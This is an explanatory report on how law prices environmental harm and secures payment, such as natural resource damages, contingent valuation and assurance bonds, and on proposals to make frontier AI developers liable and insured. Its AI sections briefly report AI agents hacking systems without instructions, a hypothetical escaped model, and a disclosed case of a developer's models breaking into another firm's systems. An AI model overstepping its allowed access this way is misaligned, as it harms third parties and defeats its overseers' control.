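The government needs a figure for dead seabirds before it can bill the polluter, and a figure for the harm that a new chemical might do in 30 years before it can decide how much security to demand. Neither has a going rate, whereas an engineer can estimate the cost of removing an oil platform from the going rates for ships, crews and cement.

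### Public trustees and the $15 seal

When an oil spill ruins a fishing season, the fishermen can claim their lost profits. Nobody owns wild seals, so American law lets public trustees claim compensation for harm to them on everyone's behalf. This compensation, called natural resource damages, covers injury to wildlife and habitat and the public's lost use of them. Under Superfund, only federal, state and tribal trustees can claim it, according to the Congressional Research Service. They must spend the money restoring or replacing the damaged resources, or acquiring equivalent ones.

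Congress told the Interior Department to write rules for measuring damage to natural resources by December 1982, and Interior finished the main ones in August 1986. Under these rules, a polluter owed the cost of restoration or the value of the lost use, whichever was less. If the resource had a competitive market, the market price set the value of its use. Ten states and three environmental groups challenged the rules in court.

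In *Ohio v. U.S. Department of the Interior*, the D.C. Circuit (1989) gave the example of a spill that kills a colony of fur seals. Under Interior's rules, the polluter would owe about $15 a seal, the price of a pelt.

The court held that Congress had made restoration cost the normal measure of damages for harm to nature, unless restoration is impossible or would cost grossly more than the resource is worth. Interior had reasoned like a car owner who would not spend $8,000 repairing a car worth $5,000. But trustees have to spend damages on restoration, and $15 a seal would not restore a colony.

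The court also held that market price could be one factor in valuing a resource but not the main one. For example, the government keeps admission fees at national parks low to encourage visitors, so the fees are a poor measure of what the parks are worth. The judges told Interior to reconsider two kinds of value that it had largely excluded. Option value is what people would pay to keep the chance of using a place later. Existence value is what they would pay to preserve a place they never expect to visit.

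The court did uphold Interior's 10% discount rate. At that rate, a polluter whose damage will require $1m of restoration work in 20 years owes about $149,000 today. That sum will cover the work only if the trustees can earn 10% a year on it.

### Asking people what nature is worth

Economists can't use spending on visits to measure how much Alaska's coast matters to people who care about it but never go there. Contingent valuation instead surveys people on what they would pay to protect a resource. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues carried out the best-known example for the state of Alaska after the Exxon Valdez spill, and describe it in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003).

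The researchers spent 18 months developing the questionnaire. Interviewers then spoke face to face with 1,043 people across the country. They described the damage and a plan to prevent another such spill by having ships escort tankers through Prince William Sound. Each person said whether they would vote for the plan if it cost their household a one-off tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, depending on the version of the survey. The interviewer then asked again, with a higher price for those who had said yes and a lower one for those who had said no. Someone who accepted $30 but refused $60 valued the plan at between those amounts.

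When two designs seemed equally sound, the researchers chose the one likely to produce a lower figure. They showed no pictures of oiled birds and counted "don't know" answers as "no". Even so, the total depended heavily on which average they multiplied by the roughly 91m households the sample represented.

| Measure | Per household | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Median, used in the original report | $30 | $2.8bn |
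| Lowest mean consistent with the answers | $54 | $4.87bn |
| Mean from a fitted curve | $79 | $7.19bn |

The median is the most stable of these figures but the least suitable for calculating a total. Suppose one household would pay nothing, another $30 and a third $270. Together they would pay $300, but multiplying the median by three gives only $90. If people answered honestly, the $2.8bn total was too low because it was based on the median.

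A much bigger issue was whether to believe the survey answers at all. The economists Hausman, Leonard and McFadden valued the recreation lost in Prince William Sound at only about $4m, so nearly all of the $2.8bn came from people who had lost no direct use of it.

#### The objections and the 1993 panel

Exxon sponsored a conference at which economists attacked the method. One objection was that respondents can name generous amounts because they never have to pay them. Another was that they may be expressing concern about the environment in general. If households would pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, a court cannot use their answers to determine what a polluter owes for a particular spill.

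The Alaska survey provides some evidence against both objections. Only three respondents agreed to pay more than 2% of their income. People who expected worse damage without the escort ships said they would pay more, and people who doubted that the plan would work said they would pay less. A repeat survey two years later gave almost the same results. But the researchers did not describe spills of different sizes to different respondents, and people who care more about the coast may also expect worse damage. The link between expected damage and willingness to pay is therefore only modest evidence that the answers depended on the size of the harm. Neither survey shows that people would actually have paid.

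The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency responsible for marine resources, asked a panel of experts to settle the dispute. Two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, led it. In 1993 the panel concluded that such surveys give "useful information" about damages, including existence value, if they meet strict conditions. These included:

- face-to-face interviews with a random sample of the public and a high response rate;
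- a yes-or-no vote on a specific plan at a specific cost;
- an accurate description of the plan, and cautious choices in the survey's design;
- thorough testing beforehand, and questions to check that people understood and believed what they heard.

Carson and colleagues say their survey had already met most of the conditions. Meeting them takes so much time and money that a full survey makes sense only for very large spills.

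Exxon's settlement with the federal and Alaskan governments came to roughly a third of the survey's figure. The Coast Guard later introduced a prevention programme much like the one in the survey and justified its cost by the damage it would avoid, which it valued using the settlement. In one incident, a tanker with steering trouble was about 100 feet from the rocks when its escort ship pushed it away.

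### Paying in habitat

During the 1990s, trustees increasingly used restoration as the measure of damages. *Compensation for Natural Resource Damages from Oil Spills* explains that a polluter under the Oil Pollution Act owes both restoration and compensation for what the public loses until the resource recovers. Trustees often calculate this compensation with habitat equivalency analysis, which measures the loss as an amount of habitat. The polluter then pays for enough new habitat to make up for the loss.

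Suppose a spill wipes out 100 acres of marsh, which then recovers over four years. An acre-year is what a healthy acre provides in a year, such as food and shelter for fish. The method discounts later years, here at 3% a year, because people prefer benefits sooner.

| Years after the spill | Share of function lost | Acre-years lost | Discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 100.0 |
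| 1 | 75% | 75 | 72.8 |
| 2 | 50% | 50 | 47.1 |
| 3 | 25% | 25 | 22.9 |
| Total | | 250 | 242.8 |

Now suppose the polluter can build new marsh that starts working five years after the spill and lasts for 20 years. Each new acre provides 13.2 discounted acre-years, so the polluter owes

*242.8 ÷ 13.2 ≈ 18.4 acres*.

If new marsh costs $100,000 an acre, the bill is about $1.8m, plus the cost of restoring the original marsh. At a 10% discount rate, the polluter would owe about 39 acres instead of about 18, because the new marsh's benefits come later than the losses they offset.

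The method doesn't require asking anyone what a marsh is worth, so it is easier to defend in court. But it assumes that the public values an acre of new marsh as much as an acre of the old one. Carson and colleagues object that nobody can tell how much replacement habitat is enough without knowing how much people valued what they lost. They have a professional stake in surveys, but their point is good when a spill kills animals that no project can readily replace, and matters much less for an ordinary marsh.

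Restoration does not remove the need to value nature, because the *Ohio* ruling excuses a polluter from restoration that costs grossly more than the resource is worth. The $2bn that Exxon spent on response and restoration looks grossly excessive if the damage was $4m of lost recreation, but reasonable if it was $2.8bn.

In practice, the parties often negotiate the figure. GAO counted 98 Superfund settlements for natural resources by April 1995 and found that the vast majority had used an abbreviated assessment. Officials said they did only as much detailed analysis as they needed to reach a settlement at reasonable cost.

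#### Two figures for the Deepwater Horizon

BP's settlement included up to $8.8bn for natural resources, a sum based mainly on restoration costs. NOAA had also commissioned a survey in May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. It found that households were willing to pay an average of $153 for a programme to prevent a similar spill, or $17.2bn nationwide (Virginia Tech, 2017). The trustees could have used this estimate in their negotiations, since Richard Carson, who worked on the survey, said it was available before the settlement (UC San Diego, *Economists price BP oil spill damage to natural resources at $17.2 billion*).

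The two figures measure different things, and a settlement also reflects each side's chance of losing in court, so the gap does not prove that BP paid half of what it should have. The lead author's university says that the survey's method answered the criticisms of the Exxon Valdez work (University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Putting a value on natural assets* (2017)), but its respondents, like those in the earlier work, did not have to pay. If the survey is roughly right, restoration cost alone understates the harm, and an oil company that expected to pay only that cost would have too little reason to prevent a spill. BP faced more than that, since it also paid penalties and private claims.

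### A bond for the worst case

Trustees can count the birds that have died, but a regulator setting security for a new technology has to put a figure on harm that may never happen. In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, Costanza and Perrings (1990) proposed that the firm introducing the technology deposit the full amount of the worst damage that could plausibly follow in an interest-bearing account. The firm would get the money back only by proving that the damage had not happened or would not happen. If damage did occur, the bond would pay for repairs and compensate the victims. The firm would also pay directly for any damage already known.

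Costanza and Cornwell (1992), in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, use the worst case instead of the expected loss because the odds of some harms are unknown. Car accidents are a risk that insurers can price because they know how often accidents happen. The effects of a newly invented chemical are truly uncertain, but scientists may still be able to describe how bad they could be.

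Suppose scientists estimate the worst credible damage from a new solvent at $100m. The manufacturer deposits that sum as a bond in an account paying 4%, although it could have earned 10% by investing in its own business. The bond costs it $6m a year. If research shows that the solvent breaks down quickly in soil, and the worst case falls to $40m, the company gets $60m back and its yearly cost falls to $2.4m. Those savings would cover the cost of a $10m study in less than three years. Switching to a safer solvent would also release part of the bond.

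Under ordinary liability, ignorance tends to protect the company. A neighbour who falls ill has to prove that the solvent was the cause, and a company that studies its own product may produce evidence against itself. The bond shifts the burden of proof to the company, whose money stays locked up as long as the danger is unclear. This gives the company a reason to investigate the danger. Costanza and Cornwell propose that an independent body, working much like a court, decide how much to refund and when.

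#### What could go wrong

The proposal needs a credible figure for the worst case, which is hardest to find when a technology is new. Contingent valuation and habitat equivalency analysis can help price a described injury, but someone still has to decide which injuries are plausible. If the estimate is too low, the bond will not cover the damage. If it includes every harm that nobody can rule out, useful products may never reach the market. Even a company with a safe product may wait decades for its refund if the suspected harm would be slow to appear.

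Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, looked to research on employment for further problems with environmental bonds. Economists had studied making workers post a bond that they would lose if they shirked, and some of the reasons employers rarely do this also apply to polluters.

The most obvious problem with requiring a bond for the full worst-case harm is that many firms cannot spare the money. Suppose a plant has a 1% chance each year of causing $1bn of damage. The expected harm is $10m a year, but locking up $1bn costs the owner $60m a year if the money could have earned 6% elsewhere. If the plant is worth $30m a year to society before counting the expected harm and the bond, it should operate, but the bond would close it. Shavell concluded from a less extreme version of this problem that the best level of required cover may be below the full harm.

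Costanza and Cornwell think the lost return would be minimal on average, but that is hard to believe for a growing company that can barely borrow. They suggest that small firms could form associations to share the burden, or move to safer work. They note that sureties usually charge 1% to 5% of a bond's value, but those rates come from familiar obligations such as construction. A surety for the solvent would have to either price a danger with unknown odds, the kind of problem that led insurers to abandon pollution cover, or demand collateral, which would tie up the company's money anyway.

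Bonds also create moral hazard for whoever holds them. An employer can accuse a good worker of shirking in order to keep the worker's bond, and a regulator could likewise claim a bond from a firm that had met its obligations. An independent tribunal would reduce this risk. So far, American regulators have more often been too lenient. Wyoming let Alpha keep mining without valid security, and New Mexico rarely pursued forfeited well bonds. A regulator holding $1bn in cash against a disputed harm might be more tempted to make an unjustified claim.

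A bond also works badly when nobody can observe who caused the harm. Shogren and colleagues give the example of farm runoff. If fertiliser from 200 farms reaches the same river, the regulator cannot easily tell which farmers should lose their bonds. Taking money from all of them would punish the careful farmers, and the careless ones would bear only a small part of the cost.

The evidence that a worst-case bond would change behaviour is thin. Cornwell and Costanza (1994) tested the idea with a computer game in which players ran a simulated firm. Such a game can show whether people understand the incentives, but not whether regulators would set sensible bonds or banks would finance them.

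### What regulators have actually bonded

Estimators calculate a mine bond by pricing the work needed to restore the site. The costs include the rental of earthmoving equipment near the site, fuel, local wages, demolition and seed, according to the National Academies' *Hardrock Mining on Federal Lands* (1999). Estimators use a manufacturer's handbook to work out how fast each machine can move the soil. Nobody has to value the landscape, because the permit already sets the condition in which the operator must leave it. Most programmes also let the regulator review the bond amount later.

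Gerard (2000), in *The law and economics of reclamation bonds*, sees reclamation bonds as a way to enforce a standard. They don't necessarily produce the best balance of costs and benefits, since the standard may be too strict or too lax. A bond for regrading a hillside also does not pay for a poisoned river, and Gerard argues that bonds should supplement liability, not replace it.

A bond that covers the full cost of restoration may still not get it done promptly. If an operator pays a bank 2.5% a year to guarantee $10m of restoration, finishing a year early saves it only $250,000 in fees. *Optimal environmental policy design for mine rehabilitation and pollution* (White, Doole and colleagues, 2012) examines this problem using a model of a mineral sands company in Western Australia. It recommends combining a bond, which provides money if the company fails, with a yearly tax on land the company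 has damaged but not yet restored. The tax alone was the most efficient policy in most of its scenarios, but would not protect the public if the company went bankrupt.

Governments have most often required bonds for obligations that are certain to fall due and easy to define, such as restoring mines, plugging wells, capping landfills and removing platforms. Contractors already do such work, so the regulator can estimate the cost, check the result and hire someone else if the operator defaults. Many of these bonds have still been too small, but mostly because of low fixed amounts and waivers. Resources for the Future's *Show Me the Money* credits stronger bonds with much of the improvement in coal reclamation since 1977. But it also says that treating mine drainage in Pennsylvania alone would cost at least $1bn, mainly at abandoned mines.

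For harm that may never happen, regulators usually require insurance or a guarantee only up to a fixed limit. Under the Oil Pollution Act, that limit can be far below the cost of a worst-case spill.

Gerard and Wilson (2009), in *Environmental bonds and the challenge of long-term carbon sequestration*, consider a harder case, bonds for storing carbon dioxide underground. Bonds have worked well for making defendants appear in court, builders finish their contracts and businesses pay their taxes, all clear duties that normally end within a few years. Stored carbon dioxide has to stay underground for the long term, and someone must keep monitoring the site after the company has stopped earning money from it. A regulator can estimate the cost of plugging the injection wells much as it would for an oil well. It is much harder to decide how large a bond should be for a leak that might occur a century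 later, or when the company should get its money back.

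## Proposals to make AI developers liable and insured

By December 2026 three American states had passed safety laws for frontier AI developers, but none of these laws required developers to carry insurance or post financial security. No other jurisdiction seems to have required it either. Bills in Congress and state legislatures deal mainly with who should be liable for harm. Most proposals for ensuring that whoever is liable can pay come from academics.

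### What three states require

California's law has mostly been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, said the new law focused on transparency rather than liability.

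New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have to file disclosures, publish documents on how they manage risk and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring a yearly independent third-party audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500m, and many of those duties begin only in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). An insurer could use the audits to tell careful developers from careless ones, much as it uses a fuel tank's age and material to judge risk, though it would have few past AI accidents to compare the audit results with.

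The strictest state bills have failed, while those close to existing industry practice have passed, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have reduced liability. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would have been liable for a disaster only if it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill, which covered events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1bn of property damage (PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*). The bill was not among the enacted laws listed in Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* in August 2026.

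### The debate in Washington

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, takes the same view. On 9 October a new White House task force told developers to disclose incidents at once and remedy any harm, but it did not specify the consequences for those that failed to comply (Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

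Bessent's principle goes further than the law he wants to rely on. The main federal law on hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent breaks into a system without instructions. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, pointed out that nobody may be liable when an agent does something a human could be prosecuted for. A victim can still sue for negligence, but few precedents show how careful a developer must be, or how to divide the blame between the developer and the business using the model.

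Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, was more optimistic about existing law at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He argued that state tort law could adapt to AI, as it has to other new technologies, and that the Federal Trade Commission could use its powers against unfair practices. Even so, he urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Most Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China instead.

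Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the hacking law to make a developer liable for hacking by its agents if the developer knew or should have known that they could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026). This is close to a negligence rule, so a careful developer would owe nothing. But the bill also carries criminal penalties, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. The threat of prison could influence managers even if their company were too poor to pay damages.

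The CLAIM Act would go further by making developers liable for harm their agents cause, even if the developers had taken reasonable care. Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, released a draft on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the draft is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue.

Other federal bills borrow from the law on defective products. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, proposed a federal right to sue under product liability, with separate rules for developers and for businesses that deploy their systems. Another draft would require developers and these businesses to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

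Anthropic's draft bill resembles a permit system. According to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026), it would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1bn of damage. Developers would also have to test their models and give independent evaluators access to them. These rules could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but would not compensate anyone if the government misjudged the danger.

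### The ARCH Act, clause by clause

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published the most detailed strict-liability proposal, a model bill for state legislatures. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would declare the development and release of frontier models "abnormally dangerous", a legal category that already covers activities such as blasting.

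#### How much harm triggers it

Strict liability would apply if a model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1bn of property damage within 12 months.

Deaths and injuries count towards the threshold whether they come from one event or build up over 12 months across all of a developer's models.

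Superfund has no damage threshold like the ARCH Act's. Under the ARCH Act, victims of a $1.1bn accident could rely on strict liability, but victims of a $900m accident would still have to use ordinary law and usually prove negligence or a defect. The Oil Pollution Act does roughly the reverse, imposing strict liability only up to its cap. The ARCH Act therefore reserves strict liability for the accidents that developers are least likely to be able to pay for in full.

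#### Who pays, and how they share the bill

Every frontier developer in the "chain of development" would be jointly and severally liable. The chain includes the company that trained the original model, any that substantially modified it, and any that released the files needed to run it. It excludes companies whose contribution was too remote to count as a legal cause of the harm. A developer could not escape liability by arguing that its model acted autonomously, and the bill contains none of Superfund's three defences.

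Suppose one company trains a model, a second retrains it to work as an agent, and the agent does $3bn of damage. If the second company is bankrupt, the first owes all $3bn. If both are solvent, they split the $3bn according to how much each caused the harm. The bill does not let a company limit what it owes victims by proving that the harm is divisible, as the railways did in the Arvin case.

The chain also covers distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A developer could therefore be liable for a model that a rival distilled from its own without permission, unless a court found the connection too remote. This is a questionable way to encourage care, because a developer has limited control over what others do with its model's outputs.

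A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has used more than a set amount of computing power for training, for which the draft suggests 10²⁶ operations. If a small firm strips the safeguards from a large developer's model, only the large developer is liable under the Act. The small firm remains liable under other law, but it may not have the money to pay damages.

#### Five years for open weights

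Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run or modify it. The ARCH Act would make these developers strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of those weights within five years of release. Superfund sets no similar limit on how long a company stays liable for its waste.

A five-year period lets insurers price the risk over a definite time. But a developer can't recall published weights, and a model could become more dangerous as people find new ways to use it. The draft is also unclear about whether liability ends after five years. The general clause has no time limit, and the chain of development includes companies that release weights, so a court might still hold such a company liable after that.

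#### Exemptions

The Act would exempt businesses that deploy a model or build it into a product, as well as cloud providers, users and universities, unless they are under common control with the developer. They could still be sued for negligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that these parties have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. The Act would also void contracts that make exempt parties reimburse a developer for its liability.

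This protects small businesses, but it gives a business that deploys a model recklessly no added reason to be careful. Superfund instead makes almost everyone involved with a site liable and lets them argue over their shares. The ARCH Act would probably produce fewer lawsuits than Superfund, since only a handful of companies could be in the chain.

Lenders, investors and parent companies are exempt unless they have day-to-day authority over how the developer builds or releases models. Congress adopted a similar rule for lenders in 1996, and the Supreme Court adopted one for parent companies in *Bestfoods*. Studies by Bellon and by Akey and Appel found that pollution rose after these changes. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and an exemption like this would give such investors less reason to insist on safety.

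| Feature | ARCH Act | Superfund |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes, above the harm thresholds | Yes, with no threshold |
| Joint and several liability | Yes, among frontier developers in the chain | Yes, unless a party proves that the harm is divisible |
| Contribution | By each developer's part in causing the harm | By what the court considers fair |
| Retroactive liability | No clause providing for it | Yes |
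| Passive lenders | Exempt | Exempt |
| Personal injury | Covered | Not covered |
| Fund for unpaid shares | None | Trust fund |
| Security in advance | None | Power to require it, never used |

The last two rows matter most for victims. The Future of Life Institute says that a single failure could do more harm than any insurer could absorb, and that strict liability would give developers a "powerful incentive" to make models safe. But a developer facing harm on that scale would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages, which weakens the incentive.

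A federal law could also stop states from adopting the bill. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's effect on a law like the ARCH Act would depend on whether Congress exempted state liability rules.

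### Where the money could come from

Suppose a developer that can pay $20bn has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a $100bn disaster, and a precaution costing $50m a year would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent an expected $100m of harm a year but save the developer only $20m in expected liability, so strict liability alone would not give the developer enough financial reason to take it. The main proposals for covering harm beyond what the developer can pay differ in who would provide the money.

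#### Compulsory insurance

Weil proposed combining strict liability with compulsory insurance in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In the example, if the developer had $40bn of cover priced by risk, taking the precaution would cut its premium by $40m a year. Together with the $20m the developer already saves, this would be enough to pay for the precaution. But OpenAI's reported $300m of cover is less than 1% of $40bn, and many insurers are excluding AI from their ordinary policies.

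Weil would also have courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose an escaped model does $10m of damage, and a court decides that the incident had a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming the $100bn disaster. The developer could not have paid $80bn of that, so the court might add a thousandth of $80bn, or $80m, in punitive damages. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still has money. But the court would have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen, and the two sides' experts could easily differ by a factor of 100.

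#### Cover modelled on nuclear power

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposed copying the nuclear industry's liability rules for AI. The developer would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a limit, nobody else could be sued, and insurance would be compulsory. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of a large American reactor carries about $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute, which brings the total available to about $16bn.

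The United States has more than 90 large reactors to share that bill, but only a few frontier AI developers. Five developers would each have to contribute about $3.2bn to reach $16bn, which is less than a sixth of the cost of a $100bn disaster. A limit on liability also weakens a rich developer's incentive to take care, as the cap in the Oil Pollution Act does. In another 2024 paper, Trout suggested that the government insure the losses that private insurers can't cover and charge developers fees based on their risk. That would provide more money, but officials would have to estimate a risk that insurers could not.

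#### Shared residual liability and mutual insurance

Friedman would make frontier developers share whatever the responsible company could not pay. In the example, four rivals that could each pay $20bn would supply the missing $80bn. The careless developer would still save only $20m a year by taking the precaution, but its rivals would together save $80m. The rivals would therefore have good reason to inspect its work, share safety methods or even help pay for the precaution.

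They could do this only if they had access to one another's work, which competitors are reluctant to give. Paying for the disaster would also bankrupt all five companies, so a workable law would need to cap each one's share. The money might also disappear when victims need it, because if the accident turned customers and investors against AI, every developer's value could fall at once, as coal companies' values did in 2015.

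In September 2026, *Lawfare*, an online legal publication, proposed a mutual insurer, which would formalize this mutual supervision. The developers would own the insurer and pay premiums into it in advance. Its staff would inspect them, so rivals would not need to see each other's secrets. Shipowners' P&I clubs work similarly, but they insure most of the world's large ships, while an AI mutual would have few members and closely related risks. It would need outside reinsurance or many years of premiums before it could pay for a catastrophe.

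#### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into an account and earn a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, the account pays out and they lose their money; otherwise they get it back when the bond expires. AI developers could issue similar bonds that pay victims. A safer developer could offer investors a lower rate, and the money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt.

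The bond's trigger would be harder to define for an AI disaster than for a hurricane, where instruments record the wind speed. Investors might spend years disputing whether a model had caused a power cut or a disease outbreak. A bond could instead pay out for any disaster above a certain size, whatever its cause, but then the developer's precautions would have little effect on the bond's price.

The table compares the plans using the same example. It assumes that insurers and investors can observe the precaution, except where the premium is flat.

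| Arrangement | Available for the $100bn disaster | Developer's yearly saving from the $50m precaution | Takes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $20bn | $20m | No |
| $40bn of insurance priced by risk | $60bn | $60m | Yes |
| $40bn of insurance at a flat premium | $60bn | $20m | No |
| Shared residual liability with four rivals | $100bn | $20m, plus $80m for the rivals | Only if the rivals press for it or help pay |
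| $40bn of catastrophe bonds priced by risk | $60bn | $60m | Yes |

#### An AI Superfund

In 2024 Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, proposed an AI Superfund modelled on Vermont's climate law of that year. The law makes large fossil fuel companies pay a share of the state's climate costs in proportion to the emissions from their products between 1995 and 2024, without requiring proof of fault. An AI Superfund could help people harmed by AI who cannot show which company's model was responsible.

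The US Chamber of Commerce and the American Petroleum Institute challenged Vermont's law in December 2024, and the federal government sued in May 2025. They mainly object that one state cannot regulate emissions from around the world, an objection that a fund created by Congress would largely avoid. A more lasting weakness is that such a fund would give AI developers little incentive to be careful, because a charge for past activity can't change that activity, and a charge based on a developer's size or sales would, like Superfund's taxes, be the same for careful and careless companies.

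### Would insurers make AI safer?

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, oppose relying on liability and insurance to make AI safe. They cite how little cyber insurers demanded of their customers. An AI insurer that required expensive tests could lose business to one that did not. Compulsory insurance might make this worse, because developers forced to buy cover would look for the least demanding insurer.

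*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025) tries to explain why insurers reduce harm in some industries but not in others. Insurers can reduce harm most where companies would otherwise take too little care, for instance because the companies are judgment-proof or racing one another. How much of that potential they realize depends on the kind of risk, the customers and the structure of the insurance market. The paper finds considerable potential in frontier AI but expects an ordinary market to leave much of it unrealized. It suggests a mandate that covers catastrophes but not routine claims, encourages a specialist or mutual insurer, and bars developers from relying on captive insurers.

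The fuel-tank and cyber evidence is consistent with this account. Insurers could easily inspect tanks and price their risk, while cyber insurers faced hackers who kept changing their methods. Frontier AI looks more like cyber, which supports Schwarcz and Wolff's view. However, a specialist insurer that had only five customers and tens of billions of dollars at stake could examine each customer far more closely than a cyber insurer with thousands of small policies. The ban on captives would also have an immediate effect, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up captives.

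## How AI harms differ from pollution, and what that means for required security

Most proposals for making AI developers liable and insured borrow from pollution law, so their success depends on how closely AI harms resemble pollution. Some differences weaken liability by making it harder for victims to win claims, while others weaken assurance by making security harder to set, price or collect on.

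### Tracing harm to a model

An inspector can test groundwater for a pesticide, but harm done with AI often leaves no evidence that AI was involved. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI played a part, let alone whose AI it was. This weakens liability, because the victim does not know whom to sue. It also weakens assurance, because an insurer or surety pays only after someone shows that its customer owes money.

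Critics can overstate how much harder AI harms are to trace than pollution. A water sample identifies a chemical but not who dumped it, and many Superfund sites had no reliable records of who had sent what waste. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what the model does, and those logs are better evidence than exists for most old dumps.

The victim still depends on the developer to keep and reveal the logs. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but a company that expects a ruinous claim has less reason to disclose such an incident. Shifting the burden of proof would help. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes European reforms and academic proposals under which a court could presume that an AI system was defective unless the defendant proved otherwise. That would not help much when a developer has published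 a model's weights, since anyone can then run the model without keeping logs.

### Misuse and the chain of companies

A rusty tank can leak without being misused, but many of the AI disasters that experts fear involve someone misusing a model, for example to write a computer worm. Courts tend not to hold a developer liable for misuse it could not have foreseen. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect developers' own warnings to count as evidence that the misuse was foreseeable. Anthropic now explicitly warns in its IPO filing that its most capable models could give malicious people useful help in pursuing dangerous weapons, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Even so, some courts have protected gun makers from liability for misuse that was plainly foreseeable.

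Misuse mainly weakens the developer's liability, but it also makes financial assurance less effective, because security covers only harm for which the developer is legally liable. Superfund makes companies liable for pollution by contractors they hire to dispose of their waste, but an AI model is more like the pesticide that Shell sold. Shell was not liable when its customer spilled it. A legislature that wanted developers to pay for misuse would have to make them liable for it explicitly.

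Several companies may also contribute to one harmful system. Tran imagines a firm in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the firm is probably liable at home, but the law has not settled whether the American company is too. Disputes over which companies are liable made Superfund expensive. They need not weaken assurance, because the law can name one party in advance and require it to provide the assurance, as the Oil Pollution Act does. An AI system also has far fewer companies behind it than the 289 generators and transporters listed at Chem-Dyne.

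### Speed, repair and loss data

Fuel from a leaking tank moves through the soil slowly, and most of the damage is local. A hijacked AI agent could do damage in many countries within hours. The developer would be just as liable, but the losses could exceed any policy limit before anyone reacted, so speed mainly weakens financial assurance. Polluted groundwater may need treatment for decades, whereas developers can stop some AI harm quickly by switching off the model, if they host it and have not published its weights.

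Much AI harm also cannot be cleaned up. A regulator can estimate the cost of restoring a mine, but no contractor can make leaked medical records private again. Courts can still put a value on deaths and lost money, but Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that election interference may not injure any one person in a way that supports a lawsuit. That weakens both liability and assurance. American law once had the same gap for wild animals and filled it by letting public trustees claim damages. Legislators could appoint trustees for harm to public institutions too, although that harm would be even harder to value than damage to a marsh.

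Insurers had a long record of fuel-tank leaks to work from, but Trout (2025) says in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that there is almost no loss data or case law for catastrophes caused by frontier AI. This lack weakens financial assurance but not liability, because a court only has to value harm that has already happened.

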